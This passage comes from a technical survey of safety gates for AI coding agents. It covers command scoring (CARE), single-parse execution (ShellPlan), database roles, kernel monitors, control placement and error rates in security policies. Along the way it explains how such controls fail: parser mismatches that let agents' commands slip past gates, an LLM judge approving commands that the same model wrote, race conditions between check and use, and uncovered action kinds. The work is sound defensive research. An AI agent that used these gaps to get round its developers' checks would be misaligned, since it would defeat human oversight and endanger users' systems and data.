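The path score depends on how sensitive the files are and whether the command reads or writes them. The pattern score comes from 139 rules, most of them based on public catalogues of attack techniques. The structure score covers risky constructions, such as sending one program's output to an interpreter. CARE allows commands that score below 0.15 and blocks those that score 0.35 or more. For scores in between, it blocks the command if it has strong evidence of one kind, and otherwise consults a language model.

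In one published example, a command uses `rsync` to copy a build directory to another machine. It scores 0.40 for its class and 0.75 for matching a pattern for transfers between machines, which gives a weighted total of 0.12 + 0.225 = 0.345. The total is just below the limit for refusal, and the language model allows the command.

Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 220 dangerous commands and 329 harmless ones:

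| Method | Dangerous commands blocked | Harmless commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 22 regular expressions | 17.3% | 0% |
| Language model judging every command | 67.3% | 11.3% |
| CARE without its language model | 75.9% | 1.8% |
| CARE | 75.9% | 0.9% |

CARE clearly does better than the simpler methods, but most of an agent's commands are harmless, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms. Liu and colleagues calculate that if 100 of 10,000 commands were dangerous, CARE would stop 76 of them, miss 24, and block about 90 harmless commands. More than half of its refusals would be mistakes. On harmless commands from separate test sets, its error rate rose to between 8 and 13 per cent. At those rates, it would block roughly 800 to 1,300 harmless commands out of the same 10,000.

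The results also depend heavily on how CARE treats unknown programs. An unknown program with no other evidence against it scores 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, which is below the limit of 0.15, so CARE allows it. When Liu and colleagues lowered the limit to 0.10, CARE blocked 96.8 per cent of dangerous commands but also 23.1 per cent of harmless ones. They got exactly the same figures when they kept the limit at 0.15 and doubled the weight of the class score. Both changes push unknown programs over the limit, which probably explains most of the increase in blocked commands. Better parsing would not settle whether to trust a program that isn't on the list.

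The language model can make CARE less effective. In another test, a model wrote 600 commands in response to requests for attacks, and 74.8 per cent of them ran successfully with no gate. CARE without its language model reduced this to 37.3 per cent, but the full version reduced it only to 52.5 per cent, because its language model cleared commands that the other checks had flagged. Liu and colleagues suspect this happened because the same model both wrote and judged the commands.

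CARE judges each command separately, so it does not cover harm that builds up over several steps. It also has no information about the Makefile's contents. Liu and colleagues present it as a way to reduce risk alongside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one.

### ShellPlan: running the plan that the gate checked

*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) restricts the language instead. Li observes that a typical gate parses a command to decide whether to allow it, then passes the original string to a shell, which parses it again. If the two interpretations differ, the gate has approved something other than what runs. Li tested the command gates of eight production coding agents and found that all eight approved some commands whose effects broke the policy.

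*ShellPlan*, Li's alternative, interprets the string only once. It compiles the string into a typed plan, checks the plan and then executes it without a shell. If the string uses a feature outside ShellPlan's subset of bash, the gate stops and asks. A plan consists of simple commands joined by sequences, conditions and pipelines, and each simple command has three parts:

```
command = ⟨ A, w0 w1 … wn, R ⟩
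```

A is a list of variable assignments that apply to this command. The first word, w0, names the program and must appear literally in the string. The other words are arguments, which can contain variables, file patterns and smaller plans whose output becomes part of the argument. R is the list of redirections. The sales agent's count becomes:

```
A    none
w0   grep
w1   -c
w2   the value of REGION
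w3   the files that match data/*.csv
R    send output to counts.txt
```

ShellPlan then checks every command in the plan, including nested ones. The policy must permit the program, and the arguments must fit the program's *positive specification*, which lists the options it may receive and how many file names it may take. ShellPlan asks about any option not on the list, following the principle of default deny. Li wrote specifications for 20 common utilities. Much of ShellPlan's protection comes from these specifications, since an earlier prototype without them allowed 32 of 55 test commands that misused ordinary utilities.

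ShellPlan also limits assignments and redirections. The only variables a command can set are those for language, time zone and display. Under a read-only policy, a command can redirect output only to `/dev/null`, which discards it, so ShellPlan would ask the developer about the count, which writes to `counts.txt`. A policy that permits writing in the workspace would allow that file.

When ShellPlan runs the plan, it expands the variables and file patterns itself. It then checks the arguments again, because a variable's value could be an option. It also confirms that the program's file is outside the workspace, so the agent cannot have replaced it. It starts the program with `execve`, a system call that takes the arguments as a list, so nothing splits or expands them a second time. If a redirection writes a file, ShellPlan checks the file's location again while opening it, in case somebody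 has replaced a directory with a link.

Li proved two theorems about this design. The first is that ShellPlan never passes any part of the string to a shell. Every process it starts directly is either a command from the approved plan or one of a few fixed, read-only checks.

By the second theorem, a plan in which every program has a specification can write only to permitted redirection targets, apart from temporary files used for sorting and an index that Git refreshes. The theorem assumes that the programs and settings outside the workspace are trustworthy, and that each utility behaves as its specification describes. Li tested part of the last assumption by checking whether 1,213 options treat the next word as their value. The first round found nine mismatches with the specifications, and the final round found none.

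The theorems are about the design, which earlier versions of the code did not fully match. Two audits of those versions found 33 faults, 14 of them related to security. The final version still has one known gap in its protection of repository metadata.

Li also tested ShellPlan with ten models, on 90 runs that tried to cause harm and 100 harmless ones:

| Gate | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Median delay per task |
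|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 of 90 | 93 of 100 | none |
| Language model as judge | 6 of 90 | 87 of 100 | 6.1 seconds |
| ShellPlan | 0 of 90 | 74 of 100 | 1.3 milliseconds |

The fall from 93 completed tasks to 74 partly reflects the test setup. Nobody was available to answer questions, so every "ask" became a refusal, and 40 of the harmless runs deliberately requested shell features that ShellPlan does not support. Most of the loss came from the four smaller models, which went from 33 completed tasks out of 40 to 18. The six frontier models fell only from 60 out of 60 to 56, because they often rewrote a refused command in a form that ShellPlan accepts. A company using a current frontier model would probably see a drop closer to those 4 tasks in 60.

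Li also ran ShellPlan on commands from recorded agent sessions. It accepted 75 per cent of the read-only steps in 48 bug-fixing sessions. It accepted none of the 108 read-only steps from another agent, OpenHands, because every command started by changing directory, which ShellPlan does not support. That limitation and a missing specification for `nl`, a utility that numbers lines, caused 90 per cent of the refusals. Li considers both fairly easy to fix.

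The second theorem does not cover `make`, `npm` or `pytest`, because they run code from the project. A developer can still permit them, and Li tried this with `pytest` on the recorded sessions. Of the 398 steps that ShellPlan accepted, 44 had effects that the policy did not allow, and all 44 were test runs. The sales agent needs `pytest`, so the guarantee would not cover much of its work. Li also did not address confidentiality. A specification that stops a utility from writing files doesn't necessarily stop it from reading the developer's credentials, so the operating system still needs to protect them.

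### Why the first keyword does not classify a query

SQL looks easier to classify than shell commands. Most statements begin with a verb, and `SELECT` reads data while `INSERT`, `UPDATE` and `DELETE` change it. But a `SELECT` can call functions, and some functions change data. In the PostgreSQL database system, this query advances a counter, so the next invoice will get a different number:

```
SELECT nextval('invoice_number');
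```

Developers can also store their own functions in the database. A query that calls one contains the function's name but not its code, much as `make report` contains the name of a target but not the commands it runs.

A *view* is a stored query that people can use like a table. If `orders` is a view, a query on it may read other tables and call functions that don't appear in the query's text. Even if `orders` is an ordinary table, the name can refer to different tables in different sessions, just as `grep` can refer to different programs, because PostgreSQL looks up unqualified names in a list of schemas (named groups of tables).

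A *trigger* is code that the database runs automatically when data changes. Triggers make it hard to tell from a permitted `INSERT` which tables will change. For example, inserting a refund could also update the customer's balance and queue an email. A `SELECT` does not set off triggers by itself, but it might call a function that changes a table that has them.

Keyword filters make the opposite mistake too. A filter that looks for the word "delete" anywhere in the text would refuse this harmless query:

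```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE status = 'delete requested';
```

### Checking the query in the gate or in the database

The sales agent wants to run `SELECT region, SUM(amount) FROM orders GROUP BY region`. A gate with an SQL parser could turn this into a short description:

```
statement   SELECT
tables      orders
columns     region, amount
functions   sum
```

The developer's policy could permit a single `SELECT` statement that uses only the orders table, those two columns and a few standard functions such as `sum` and `count`. This is a positive specification like those in ShellPlan, and the query fits it. If the agent later calls a function named `net_total`, the gate can detect that the name is not on the list and ask the developer before the query reaches the database. It can also tell the model which part of the query caused the problem.

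But the gate has to parse the query exactly as the server will, and SQL has many dialects. The gate also has to determine whether `orders` is a table or a view, which can change even if the policy doesn't.

The database already has this information. The developer could create a separate *role*, or database account, for the agent:

```
CREATE ROLE sales_agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT (region, amount, order_date) ON orders TO sales_agent;
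ALTER ROLE sales_agent SET default_transaction_read_only = on;
```

The harness logs in as this role. PostgreSQL checks the role's permissions after it has parsed the query and found the tables, so the check doesn't need a second parser. The grant leaves out the column of customers' notes, so the agent can't read prompt injections placed there. An `UPDATE` on the orders table fails however the agent words it.

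The last line makes the agent's transactions read-only by default. In a read-only transaction, PostgreSQL blocks changes to ordinary tables and the invoice counter, even those attempted by a function. This is useful because some functions, which are deputies in Hardy's sense, run with their owner's permissions instead of the caller's, so the limits on the agent's role do not fully contain them.

Read-only mode is weak protection on its own, because a session can normally turn it off. The role's permissions protect better, since the agent cannot grant itself new ones. The developer could also send the agent's queries to a read-only copy of the database, where no session can enable writes.

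*Row-level security* limits which rows a role can read. This policy would show the agent only orders from 2026:

```
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY this_year ON orders FOR SELECT TO sales_agent
  USING (order_date >= DATE '2026-01-01');
```

PostgreSQL applies the condition to every query from the role and reports no error when it leaves rows out, so a total for all years would be too low. That is a problem for an agent investigating why the totals are wrong. The first line also hides every row from other ordinary roles until somebody writes policies for them, so it could break the nightly report.

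The two checks would respond differently to some likely events in the sales agent's work:

| Event | Parser in the gate | Role in the database |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks for totals by region | allows | allows |
| The agent calls an unfamiliar function that changes data | asks, because the name is not in the list | runs the function if the role may call it, but a read-only transaction blocks the change |
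| Somebody replaces `orders` with a view | allows, because the text is the same | refuses until somebody grants access to the view |
| The agent needs the refunds table | asks the developer | returns a permission error |

A strict database role enforces the rule better than the gate can. The gate is the better place to request approval, so a developer can also add a parser there that does so when the database would probably refuse a query.

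The database can enforce this only if the agent has a role of its own. Many applications use one powerful account for everything, and if the harness logs in with that account, the server cannot distinguish the agent from the rest of the application. Even a strict role cannot stop the model from repeating query results in its answer or putting them in a later shell command.

Granting access to refunds is simpler here than it was in Cedar:

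```
GRANT SELECT ON refunds TO sales_agent;
```

This statement names the one operation it permits, so it avoids the mistake in the developer's Cedar edit, which also permitted deletions. However, it covers every column of the refunds table, including any that customers can write in.

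## Where the check has to sit

A gate that parses SQL queries itself can disagree with the database about which tables a query uses. Operating system researchers met the same problem when they put monitors between programs and the kernel. These monitors checked each request before the kernel carried it out, much as a gate checks tool calls. Researchers took about a decade to establish that some of the checks had to move inside the kernel.

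### Monitors in front of the kernel

In the mid-1990s, web browsers opened many downloaded documents in helper programs, such as the PostScript viewer ghostscript. PostScript is a full programming language, and older versions of ghostscript let a malicious document read or write the user's files. Like an agent, the viewer ran with its user's full authority and processed material from strangers.

*A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* (Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues, 1996) presented a monitor called Janus to contain these programs. Janus ran as a separate process and used a debugging facility in the Solaris operating system to pause the helper at selected system calls. Policy modules returned allow, deny or no comment, and Janus blocked any call that no module had allowed. It checked a program's request to open a file but not each later read or write, because a program can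 write only to files it has already opened.

Goldberg and colleagues decided against changing the kernel. Users would have needed an administrator to install the change, and a bug in it could have exposed the whole machine. With a monitor outside the kernel, the existing protections stayed in place even if the monitor failed.

Systrace was closer to a present-day gate. *Improving Host Security with System Call Policies* (Provos, 2003) describes its rules, which end in permit, deny or ask. A small kernel component handled calls that a policy always allowed or always refused. For other calls, the kernel suspended the program and consulted a policy process outside the kernel, which could show the user the details. The user could decide on that one call, add a rule for future calls or stop the program. If the policy process crashed, the kernel killed every program that process was monitoring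 so that none ran unsupervised.

### What went wrong with Janus

*Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes the mistakes made while building later versions of Janus. Many came from duplicating the kernel's work. For example, Janus recorded the type of each network connection when a program created it, but this record could later become wrong. Experienced Unix programmers wrote that code and several other people reviewed it, but nobody found the mistake until a rewrite several years later.

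Janus also used its own code to determine which file a path referred to, and that code missed some of the ways two processes can have different views of the file system. In both cases the solution was to use the kernel's result instead. Calling the kernel's path code also removed several hundred lines from Janus. A gate with its own shell parser similarly risks interpreting a command differently from the shell that runs it.

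Refusing a call can cause problems too. Some Unix services start with root privileges and then make a system call to reduce them. Garfinkel found several common services that never checked whether the call had succeeded, so a monitor that refused it would leave them running with more privileges than intended. Other programs retried a refused call forever. Garfinkel therefore prefers, where possible, to give a program its own copy of a sensitive resource instead of refusing access. Language models seem to handle refusals better, since the frontier models in Li's tests often rewrote refused commands.

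### Checking a copy of the request

Even a monitor with perfect knowledge of the kernel's rules can approve the wrong thing. When a program asks to open a file, it gives the kernel the memory address of the path, and a monitor adds a step:

```
1  the program stores a path in its memory and asks to open that file
2  the monitor copies the path, checks it and approves the request
3  the kernel copies the path from the program's memory and opens the file
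```

The approval applies to the copy from step 2, but the kernel acts on the copy from step 3. A program can have several threads, which run at the same time and share its memory. This allows a *race condition*, in which another thread changes the path between the two steps and the kernel opens a file that the monitor never checked.

Provos knew about this problem, so Systrace replaced the program's arguments with the values it had checked and kept these values where the program was not supposed to be able to change them. In *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers*, Watson (2007) found that this did not protect programs with several threads. He bypassed the protections of all three monitoring systems in the study, including Systrace. One of the others came with 23 ready-made monitors for Unix systems, and 16 of them had at least one such flaw. Those without one included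 monitors that used only the system call's number or the process's identity, which a program cannot change between the check and the use.

The same flaw affects logs. If a monitor makes a separate copy of the request for its log, the log can record a different action from the one the kernel performed.

Watson also found problems with the other repairs. Making the memory read-only during a call can break legitimate programs that keep other data nearby, and copying every argument into the kernel's memory slows the system down. Neither repair helps if the path stays the same but starts pointing to a different file.

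A better design passes the whole request once, so the monitor and the kernel use the same values. ShellPlan applies the same principle to shell commands.

For agents, the delay between check and use can be much longer, because a developer may take minutes to answer a prompt. Suppose the sales agent asks to upload a report. The developer opens the file, finds nothing wrong and approves the upload, but the nightly job regenerates the report before the upload starts. Even without an attacker, the agent sends a file that the developer never read. The harness could prevent this by copying the report before it asks and uploading that copy.

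### Hooks inside the kernel

Linux moved the check to a later point. After the NSA presented SELinux to the kernel's developers, Linus Torvalds asked for a general framework that could support competing security systems. *Linux Security Modules* (Wright, Cowan and colleagues, 2002) describes the resulting framework.

The framework adds *hooks*, which are points where the kernel calls a security module just before using an object. To open a file, the kernel first finds the file, checks for errors and applies the ordinary Unix permissions. It then passes its internal record of the file to the module, which allows or refuses the access. The module doesn't have to interpret the path again, and its decision applies to the same object the kernel is about to open.

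Most hooks can only deny access. If the Unix permissions already deny it, the kernel doesn't call the module, so the module can't reverse that decision. The main exception supports an older Linux feature that divides up root's powers and must be able to grant some access that the kernel would otherwise deny.

Watson also favoured checks inside the kernel but warned that they do not remove every race. FreeBSD's framework relies on the kernel to lock the object during a check so that nothing can change it. But the kernel cannot hold some of these locks while it waits for an ordinary process to answer, and waiting for a person would be even less practical. The developer's approval therefore has to come before the kernel's check, and the kernel still has to enforce the limits afterwards.

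### The gateway, the harness and the kernel

An agent's gate can sit in more places than Janus could, because a tool call exists before any system call is made. The gate can run inside the harness, in the kernel, or in a *gateway*, a separate service between the harness and the servers that provide its tools. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) compares the information available at each position. It is one person's proposed specification and contains no measurements, but the comparison follows from how the systems work.

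| Position | Information about meaning | Information about effects |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | tool name, arguments, the tool's declared inputs and earlier calls, but the user's task only if the harness sends it | requests and replies that pass through the gateway |
| Harness | the task, the conversation, the tool name and its arguments | calls that the harness sends out and the results that return, but not what a program does after it starts |
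| Kernel | none about the tool or task | files opened, connections made and programs started, whatever the command's wording |

When the sales agent asks to run `pytest tests/`, the harness can check whether the command fits the developer's request, and the kernel can block a connection from the test code to a stranger's server. A gateway is not involved unless the shell tool runs on a server behind it.

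A gateway is easy to add, because the harness only needs a new address for its tools. If the gateway stops working, calls through it fail instead of going ahead unchecked. A check inside the harness is easier to bypass, since a bug or forgotten code can call a tool directly.

Errico argues that kernel monitoring alone should not count as full control of an agent, because it cannot show whether an action fits the user's intent. It also cannot read the contents of most network traffic, which is encrypted. Customers of an agent that runs entirely on a vendor's machines may not control any of these positions. They would need the vendor to call their policy service before each action and wait for the decision.

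### Measuring coverage with guardscope

In November 2026, Toyoda and colleagues measured the trade-off between coverage and information. Their framework, guardscope, distinguishes 15 kinds of agent action and eight placements for controls, ranging from no control at all, through several arrangements of gateways and harness checks, to the kernel. By their analysis, a simple gateway checks one of the 15 kinds, the harness's own permission system checks five, and a control in the kernel could check 13. Controls outside the kernel miss five kinds even when combined.

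They then tested the placements with a fixed set of 15 actions, which they replayed through a real harness without a language model so that every run was the same. A separate sensor recorded what happened in the kernel, and guardscope compared this record with the control's log. A refusal counted only if the kernel record showed that the action had not happened. Before each run, guardscope also sent an action that the policy prohibited, to check that the control was working.

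Together, the gateway and harness checked all seven tool calls in the set, but the other eight actions took effect without any policy decision. ActPlane, the kernel-level product in the test, checked seven of those eight actions and none of the tool calls. On these figures, harness checks and ActPlane together would have covered 14 of the 15 actions. Adding a gateway to the harness gives a policy more information about some calls, but it doesn't extend coverage to new kinds of action.

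The 15 test actions covered only four of the 15 kinds, so the results for the other 11 come from analysis alone. ActPlane also checks far less than a kernel control could in theory, because a product checks only the operations its developers have added hooks for. And guardscope counts an action as checked even if the control makes a bad decision about it. So the test supports combining the harness with the kernel, but it can't show how much damage the combination would prevent.

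Most of the products that Toyoda and colleagues classified put the check where its coverage is narrow, and gateways form the largest group. Convenience probably explains much of this, since a kernel control has to run on the agent's own machine and work with that machine's kernel version. ActPlane failed to load on two of the kernels they tried.

### Deciding by a tool's effects

A gate in the harness could make better decisions if it had reliable information about what each tool does. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) propose getting this information from the tool's code instead of its description, which may be outdated or incomplete. In their example, a tool described as only writing a file also sends usage statistics over the network.

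Their system first analyses the code to find every kind of effect the tool could have. This alone would block too much, because the analysis can establish that a tool writes files but usually not which files, since the path arrives with each call. The tool's developer therefore wraps each effect in a small sandbox that accepts limits for that call. A second analysis confirms that no effect lacks a sandbox and that the tool cannot alter the limits. For a tool that saves the sales report, the resulting summary might be:

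```
save_report
  writes files        inside a sandbox
  uses the network    no sandbox
```

If the policy forbids network use, the gate refuses the call. If the policy permits it, the gate allows the call and sets the file sandbox to accept writes only in the repository. So the gate can allow, refuse or restrict a call, depending on its effects and whether a sandbox controls them.

Adam and colleagues compared this with simpler protections in three scenarios. Each scenario had one version in which the agent did only what the user intended and one in which something harmful happened.

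| Protection | Intended work allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around all tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis with a sandbox for each effect | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Three scenarios show that the idea can work, but not how often it would. The test also assumed that a correct policy already existed for each request. Tool developers would have to change their code, and the prototype analyses only tools written in Rust. For a tool on somebody else's server, the user would also need proof that the server runs the code the developer analysed.

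### Keeping approval separate from confinement

A developer who approves `pytest tests/` agrees to let the agent run the tests, but that approval is poor evidence that they would accept everything the test code does. If the harness offers to rerun a failed command without its sandbox, a single approval permits all of the command's effects.

A safer design keeps the two decisions apart:

```
start a command      if the policy allows it or the developer approves it
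while it runs        keep the sandbox, whoever approved the command
widen the sandbox    ask separately, and name the file, directory or host
```

Suppose the tests fail because they need data from an internal server. The harness would request permission for them to connect to that server, and approval would add only that host to the proxy's list. The credentials would remain inaccessible. Linux similarly keeps Unix permissions separate from security modules.

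The main objection is that strict sandboxes block legitimate work. In the test by Adam and colleagues, the fixed sandbox blocked a change to the shell's startup file that the developer had asked for, because its policy forbade such changes as usually harmful. Adam and colleagues expect users to quickly disable blanket restrictions that get in the way. A developer who can't run one command outside the sandbox may turn the sandbox off for the whole session, which would be worse.

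Asking about one resource at a time can mean many questions for one task. Installing a package can involve many directories and several hosts, and the first refusal may hide later ones, as it does in SELinux's enforcing mode. A developer who has to answer ten questions to install one package will want a way to skip them.

Temporary copies could remove many of these questions. The prototype by Adam and colleagues runs shell commands with a tool called `try`, which keeps file changes temporary and checks them against the policy when the command ends, before anyone decides whether to keep them. This fits Garfinkel's advice to copy a resource instead of refusing access. Adam and colleagues also suggest treating all the tool calls for one request as a single transaction, so that a late refusal doesn't leave the work half done.

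Copies don't help with data sent over the network, because nobody can take it back. Connecting to a new host therefore still requires a decision beforehand. Running a command without a sandbox seems defensible as a last resort if the prompt makes clear that this removes all limits, and if the permission covers only that one run, unlike "don't ask again".

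## Errors found in deployed policies

A check inside the kernel enforces a mistaken rule as reliably as a correct one, so it matters how often people write mistaken rules. Google keeps Android's SELinux policy in a public repository that preserves every change. Im and colleagues analysed 16,100 of these changes, or *commits*, from January 2012 to August 2018.

### Counting what a policy permits

The number of rules says little about how much an SELinux policy allows, because one rule can cover a single file or most of the system. Im and colleagues therefore broke every rule down into *boxes*. A box is one combination of subject type, object type, class and permission, which makes it the smallest thing a policy can allow. Suppose the sales agent and its helper have separate types, and an attribute groups them:

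```
attribute agents;
typeattribute agent_t agents;
typeattribute helper_t agents;

allow agents sales_repo_t : { dir file } { getattr read };
```

The last rule covers two subject types, one object type, two classes and two permissions, so it expands to 2 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 8 boxes:

```
agent_t   sales_repo_t  dir   getattr     helper_t  sales_repo_t  dir   getattr
agent_t   sales_repo_t  dir   read        helper_t  sales_repo_t  dir   read
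agent_t   sales_repo_t  file  getattr     helper_t  sales_repo_t  file  getattr
agent_t   sales_repo_t  file  read        helper_t  sales_repo_t  file  read
```

If somebody later adds a third type to `agents`, the policy permits four more boxes, although nobody has edited the rule.

Several rules can also grant the same permission, so deleting one may change nothing. In Android's policy, 23 rules each allowed the main system process to search directories of system files. An engineer who wanted to remove that permission would have had to find and change all 23.

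### The commit that made every domain unconfined

Around mid-2013, a Google engineer committed a change whose message began "Make all domains unconfined." The engineer explained that this would stop the base policy from causing denials, and that developers would tighten the rules over time. The change put every type into one domain with almost unlimited access and deleted the individual rules this made redundant.

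| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | about 1,000 | about 200 |
| Boxes permitted | 214,000 | 2,315,000 |
| Boxes per rule | about 214 | about 11,600 |

The policy permitted nearly eleven times as much as before, although its smaller number of rules made it look much simpler and perhaps stricter.

The change was deliberate, not a misconfiguration. Im and colleagues found no public explanation for it, but they suspect that competition with Apple pressured Google to ship on time. Users probably lost little protection. *Characterizing SEAndroid Policies in the Wild* (Reshetova, Bonazzi and colleagues, 2015) explains that SELinux ran only in permissive mode in Android 4.3. Version 4.4 enforced the policy for a few core programs, and version 5.0 was the first to require enforcement for every process.

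Over about a year and a half, developers kept the promise in the commit message by writing narrow rules for what each program needed, then removing large blocks of permissions from the unconfined domain. Each removal sharply reduced the number of boxes but hardly changed the number of rules. By Android 6.0, the unconfined domain was no longer in use.

A developer could do the same with an agent, starting with loose rules and tightening them later. But Google had engineers assigned to the work and apparently some help from the NSA, which contributed a burst of commits for Android 5. A small team with a working agent has less reason to go back and restrict it.

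The policy then grew again. Im and colleagues projected from past growth that the number of rules could double between mid-2018 and mid-2020, with the number of boxes growing at an accelerating rate. In Android 9, five rules together covered more than 110,000 boxes. One of them lets almost every process read every symbolic link on the device.

The number of boxes can rise without security getting weaker. In 2015, researchers disclosed Stagefright, a serious flaw in Android's media library. Google later split the media server into several services, each with fewer rights. The number of boxes for media programs rose steeply because there were more types to write rules for. The box count is therefore a better measure of how much an auditor has to review than of how much damage an attacker could do.

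Assertions could reduce that work, but those in Android cover little. As of November 2018, allow rules and `neverallow` assertions together covered only 3 per cent of all possible boxes. If a developer accidentally allowed one of the remaining boxes, no assertion would catch the mistake.

### Mistakes in phone makers' policies

Manufacturers add their own drivers and services to Android, and each addition needs rules. When Android 5.0 made SELinux enforcement compulsory, many companies had to learn to write policy quickly. Reshetova and colleagues examined the policies on eight Android 5.0 devices. Google's base policy had 4,096 allow rules. The number that manufacturers had added ranged from 652 on an Intel device to 11,825 on the LG G3.

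Many of the added rules used default labels. On the Samsung S6, rules referring to the general label for system data rose from 42 to 204. Such rules grant more access than a program needs. Reshetova and colleagues suspect that some manufacturers relied on `audit2allow`.

Manufacturers also put too many apps into the same domain. The domain for system apps had 46 rules in Google's policy and more than 900 on the LG G3. Some of the extra rules matched the needs of a preinstalled McAfee antivirus app, which used the camera and telephone functions. Every other app in that domain received the same rights.

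Some rules had no effect. One device's policy allowed ordinary apps to execute a program belonging to the phone's secure environment, but lacked the domain transition this required. Such a rule is harmless at first, but could start to matter if somebody later added the missing transition.

The most worrying rules gave rights to the domain for untrusted apps. One let those apps read kernel settings useful to an attacker, including details of how the system randomises memory. Another allowed them to read and change the data of system apps, though ordinary Unix permissions would normally prevent this. Policies that added more rules for untrusted apps contained more mistakes.

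Reshetova and colleagues searched by hand and concentrated on sensitive types, default types and untrusted apps. Their work shows which mistakes recur, but they did not count how many of the rules were wrong.

Google responded by testing more of each policy. In Android 5.0, the compatibility tests checked the assertions only for processes in Google's own domains. Version 5.1 extended the check to every process on the device, and manufacturers corrected some of the mistakes in that update. Stricter assertions also blocked access to a kernel driver that apps needed to use in some secure hardware designs, so manufacturers had to find workarounds.

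### SELinux and AppArmor on the same server

The 2007 dispute between the SELinux and AppArmor developers was mostly about mechanisms. In *Analyzing and Comparing the Protection Quality of Security Enhanced Operating Systems*, Chen, Li and Mao compared the policies that Linux distributions shipped, reasoning that very few people change them.

Their tool combined each policy with the Unix permissions and the list of running programs. It then searched for the smallest sets of programs that an attacker on the network would have to take over to load malicious code into the kernel. On Ubuntu 8.04 Server with only Unix permissions, an attacker could do this by taking over any one of the seven programs that ran as root and accepted network connections.

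Ubuntu's SELinux policy reduced that number to six, because it meaningfully confined only the printing service. Ubuntu's AppArmor policy reduced it to three. SELinux could express finer restrictions than AppArmor, but Ubuntu's SELinux policy made little use of them. On Fedora 8, whose developers had written a tighter SELinux policy, only one program was sufficient by itself.

These counts treat all programs as equally easy to take over, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is questionable. The software is from around 2008, so the counts don't describe either system today. But they are good evidence that the choice of policy can matter more than the choice of mechanism.

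Most of the six programs ran in SELinux's unconfined domain. The weakness came from missing rules, so an auditor who checked the existing rules one by one could easily have overlooked it.

### Firewalls and Android apps

Better figures come from firewalls, which filter traffic between networks using rules about addresses and ports. In *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited*, Wool (2009) looked for 36 kinds of error in 84 rule sets that companies had used between 2003 and 2005. He did not know what each company had intended, so he counted violations of widely accepted security guidelines.

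The rule sets were poorly configured. Forty-two per cent let outsiders reach Microsoft's file-sharing and related services, a common route for worms at the time. More than 60 per cent had a rule that let some machines connect to any address using any service. More than 80 per cent let over 256 addresses send email directly to the internet, although Wool concedes this may be appropriate for a small company.

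Larger rule sets had more kinds of error. For firewalls made by Check Point, one of the two vendors in the study, Wool defined complexity as follows and fitted a line to the results from both vendors:

```
complexity       =  rules × network interfaces + named objects
kinds of error   ≈  8 × log10(complexity) − 10
```

A firewall with a complexity of 100 is predicted to have 6 kinds of error, and one with a complexity of 1,000 is predicted to have 14. Wool concludes that a company should protect a new network with a separate small firewall instead of adding rules to the main one. The equivalent for agents would be a short policy for each agent instead of one large policy for all of them.

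The sample probably makes firewalls look worse than they were, because it came from companies that had bought software to audit their rules. Some reportedly bought it because their rules had become unmanageable. The fitted line also doesn't prove that complexity causes errors, since larger rule sets have more places for errors.

Wool's first study, published in 2004, covered 37 rule sets and 12 kinds of error, and found slightly fewer errors in newer versions of the software. The second study found no improvement in newer versions. Wool's explanation is that most of the original 12 errors depended on global settings, whose defaults the vendor had improved. Newer software did not help administrators write better rules of their own.

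*Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) compared the permissions that Android apps requested with those their code needed. The researchers first ran automated tests on Android 2.2 to find out which permission each system function required. They then checked 940 apps and found that about a third requested permissions they didn't use. More than half of these apps had only one unnecessary permission, and 6 per cent had more than four.

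Felt and colleagues concluded that most developers were trying to follow least privilege but lacked the information to do it. Android's documentation listed the required permissions for 78 functions, while the tests found 1,259 that needed permissions. Developers filled the gaps with guesses and advice from message boards. Unnecessary permissions also tend to stay because they don't stop anything from working, which is the reason Saltzer and Schroeder gave in favour of default deny.

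### Comparing the rates

| Finding | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can reach Microsoft services | 42% | 84 firewall rule sets |
| A rule allows any service to any address | over 60% | 84 firewall rule sets |
| The app requests an unnecessary permission | about a third | 940 Android apps |
| SELinux gives no meaningful confinement | 6 programs | 7 network programs running as root on Ubuntu 8.04 |

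Firewall administrators had more opportunities to make a mistake than app developers did, so this table doesn't show that they are more careless. A typical Check Point rule set in Wool's sample had 79 rules, and the largest had 617, while an app usually requests a handful of permissions. The researchers also defined errors differently. Wool could count a connection as an error even if the company wanted it, whereas Felt and colleagues counted a permission only if their analysis found no use for it. None of them measured the share of individual rules that were wrong, which a developer would need to estimate the risk in a new policy.

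### One wrong rule in 200

Even a low error rate per rule would add up. Codex CLI has 120 default rules for shell commands. Suppose that the author of a policy of that size gets 1 rule in 200 wrong, and that the errors are independent. The rate is invented for the example. The chance of at least one error is:

```
P(no errors)      =  (199/200)^120  ≈  0.55
P(at least one)   =  1 − 0.55       ≈  0.45
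```

With 600 rules, the chance would be about 95 per cent.

Assuming that errors are independent is convenient but unrealistic, because the same misunderstanding can affect many rules. If one author in 200 misreads the path syntax and gets all 120 rules wrong, while the other 199 make no mistakes, 1 rule in 200 is still wrong overall. However, only 0.5 per cent of the policies contain an error, and each of those is useless. A reviewer who checks ten rules from every policy would find these bad policies immediately, but would miss most of the scattered errors that would occur if errors were independent.

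The calculation also treats each rule as right or wrong by itself. In Cedar, a broad permit rule may be safe only because a forbid rule blocks the dangerous cases, so deleting the forbid rule turns the permit rule into an error. The calculation also leaves out missing rules and counts every error equally, although one mistaken Android rule might permit a single box and another more than 10,000.

### Programs without a sandbox

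Many programs have no sandbox of their own. In *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems*, Alhindi and Hallett (2024) searched the source code of four operating systems' packages for calls to seccomp, Landlock, pledge, unveil and Capsicum.

| System | Packages that use a sandbox directly | Packages that depend on one that does |
|---|---|---|
| Debian | 406 of 59,893 (0.68%) | 17% |
| Fedora | 396 of 63,706 (0.62%) | 37% |
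| OpenBSD | 114 of 7,700 (1.48%) | 25% |
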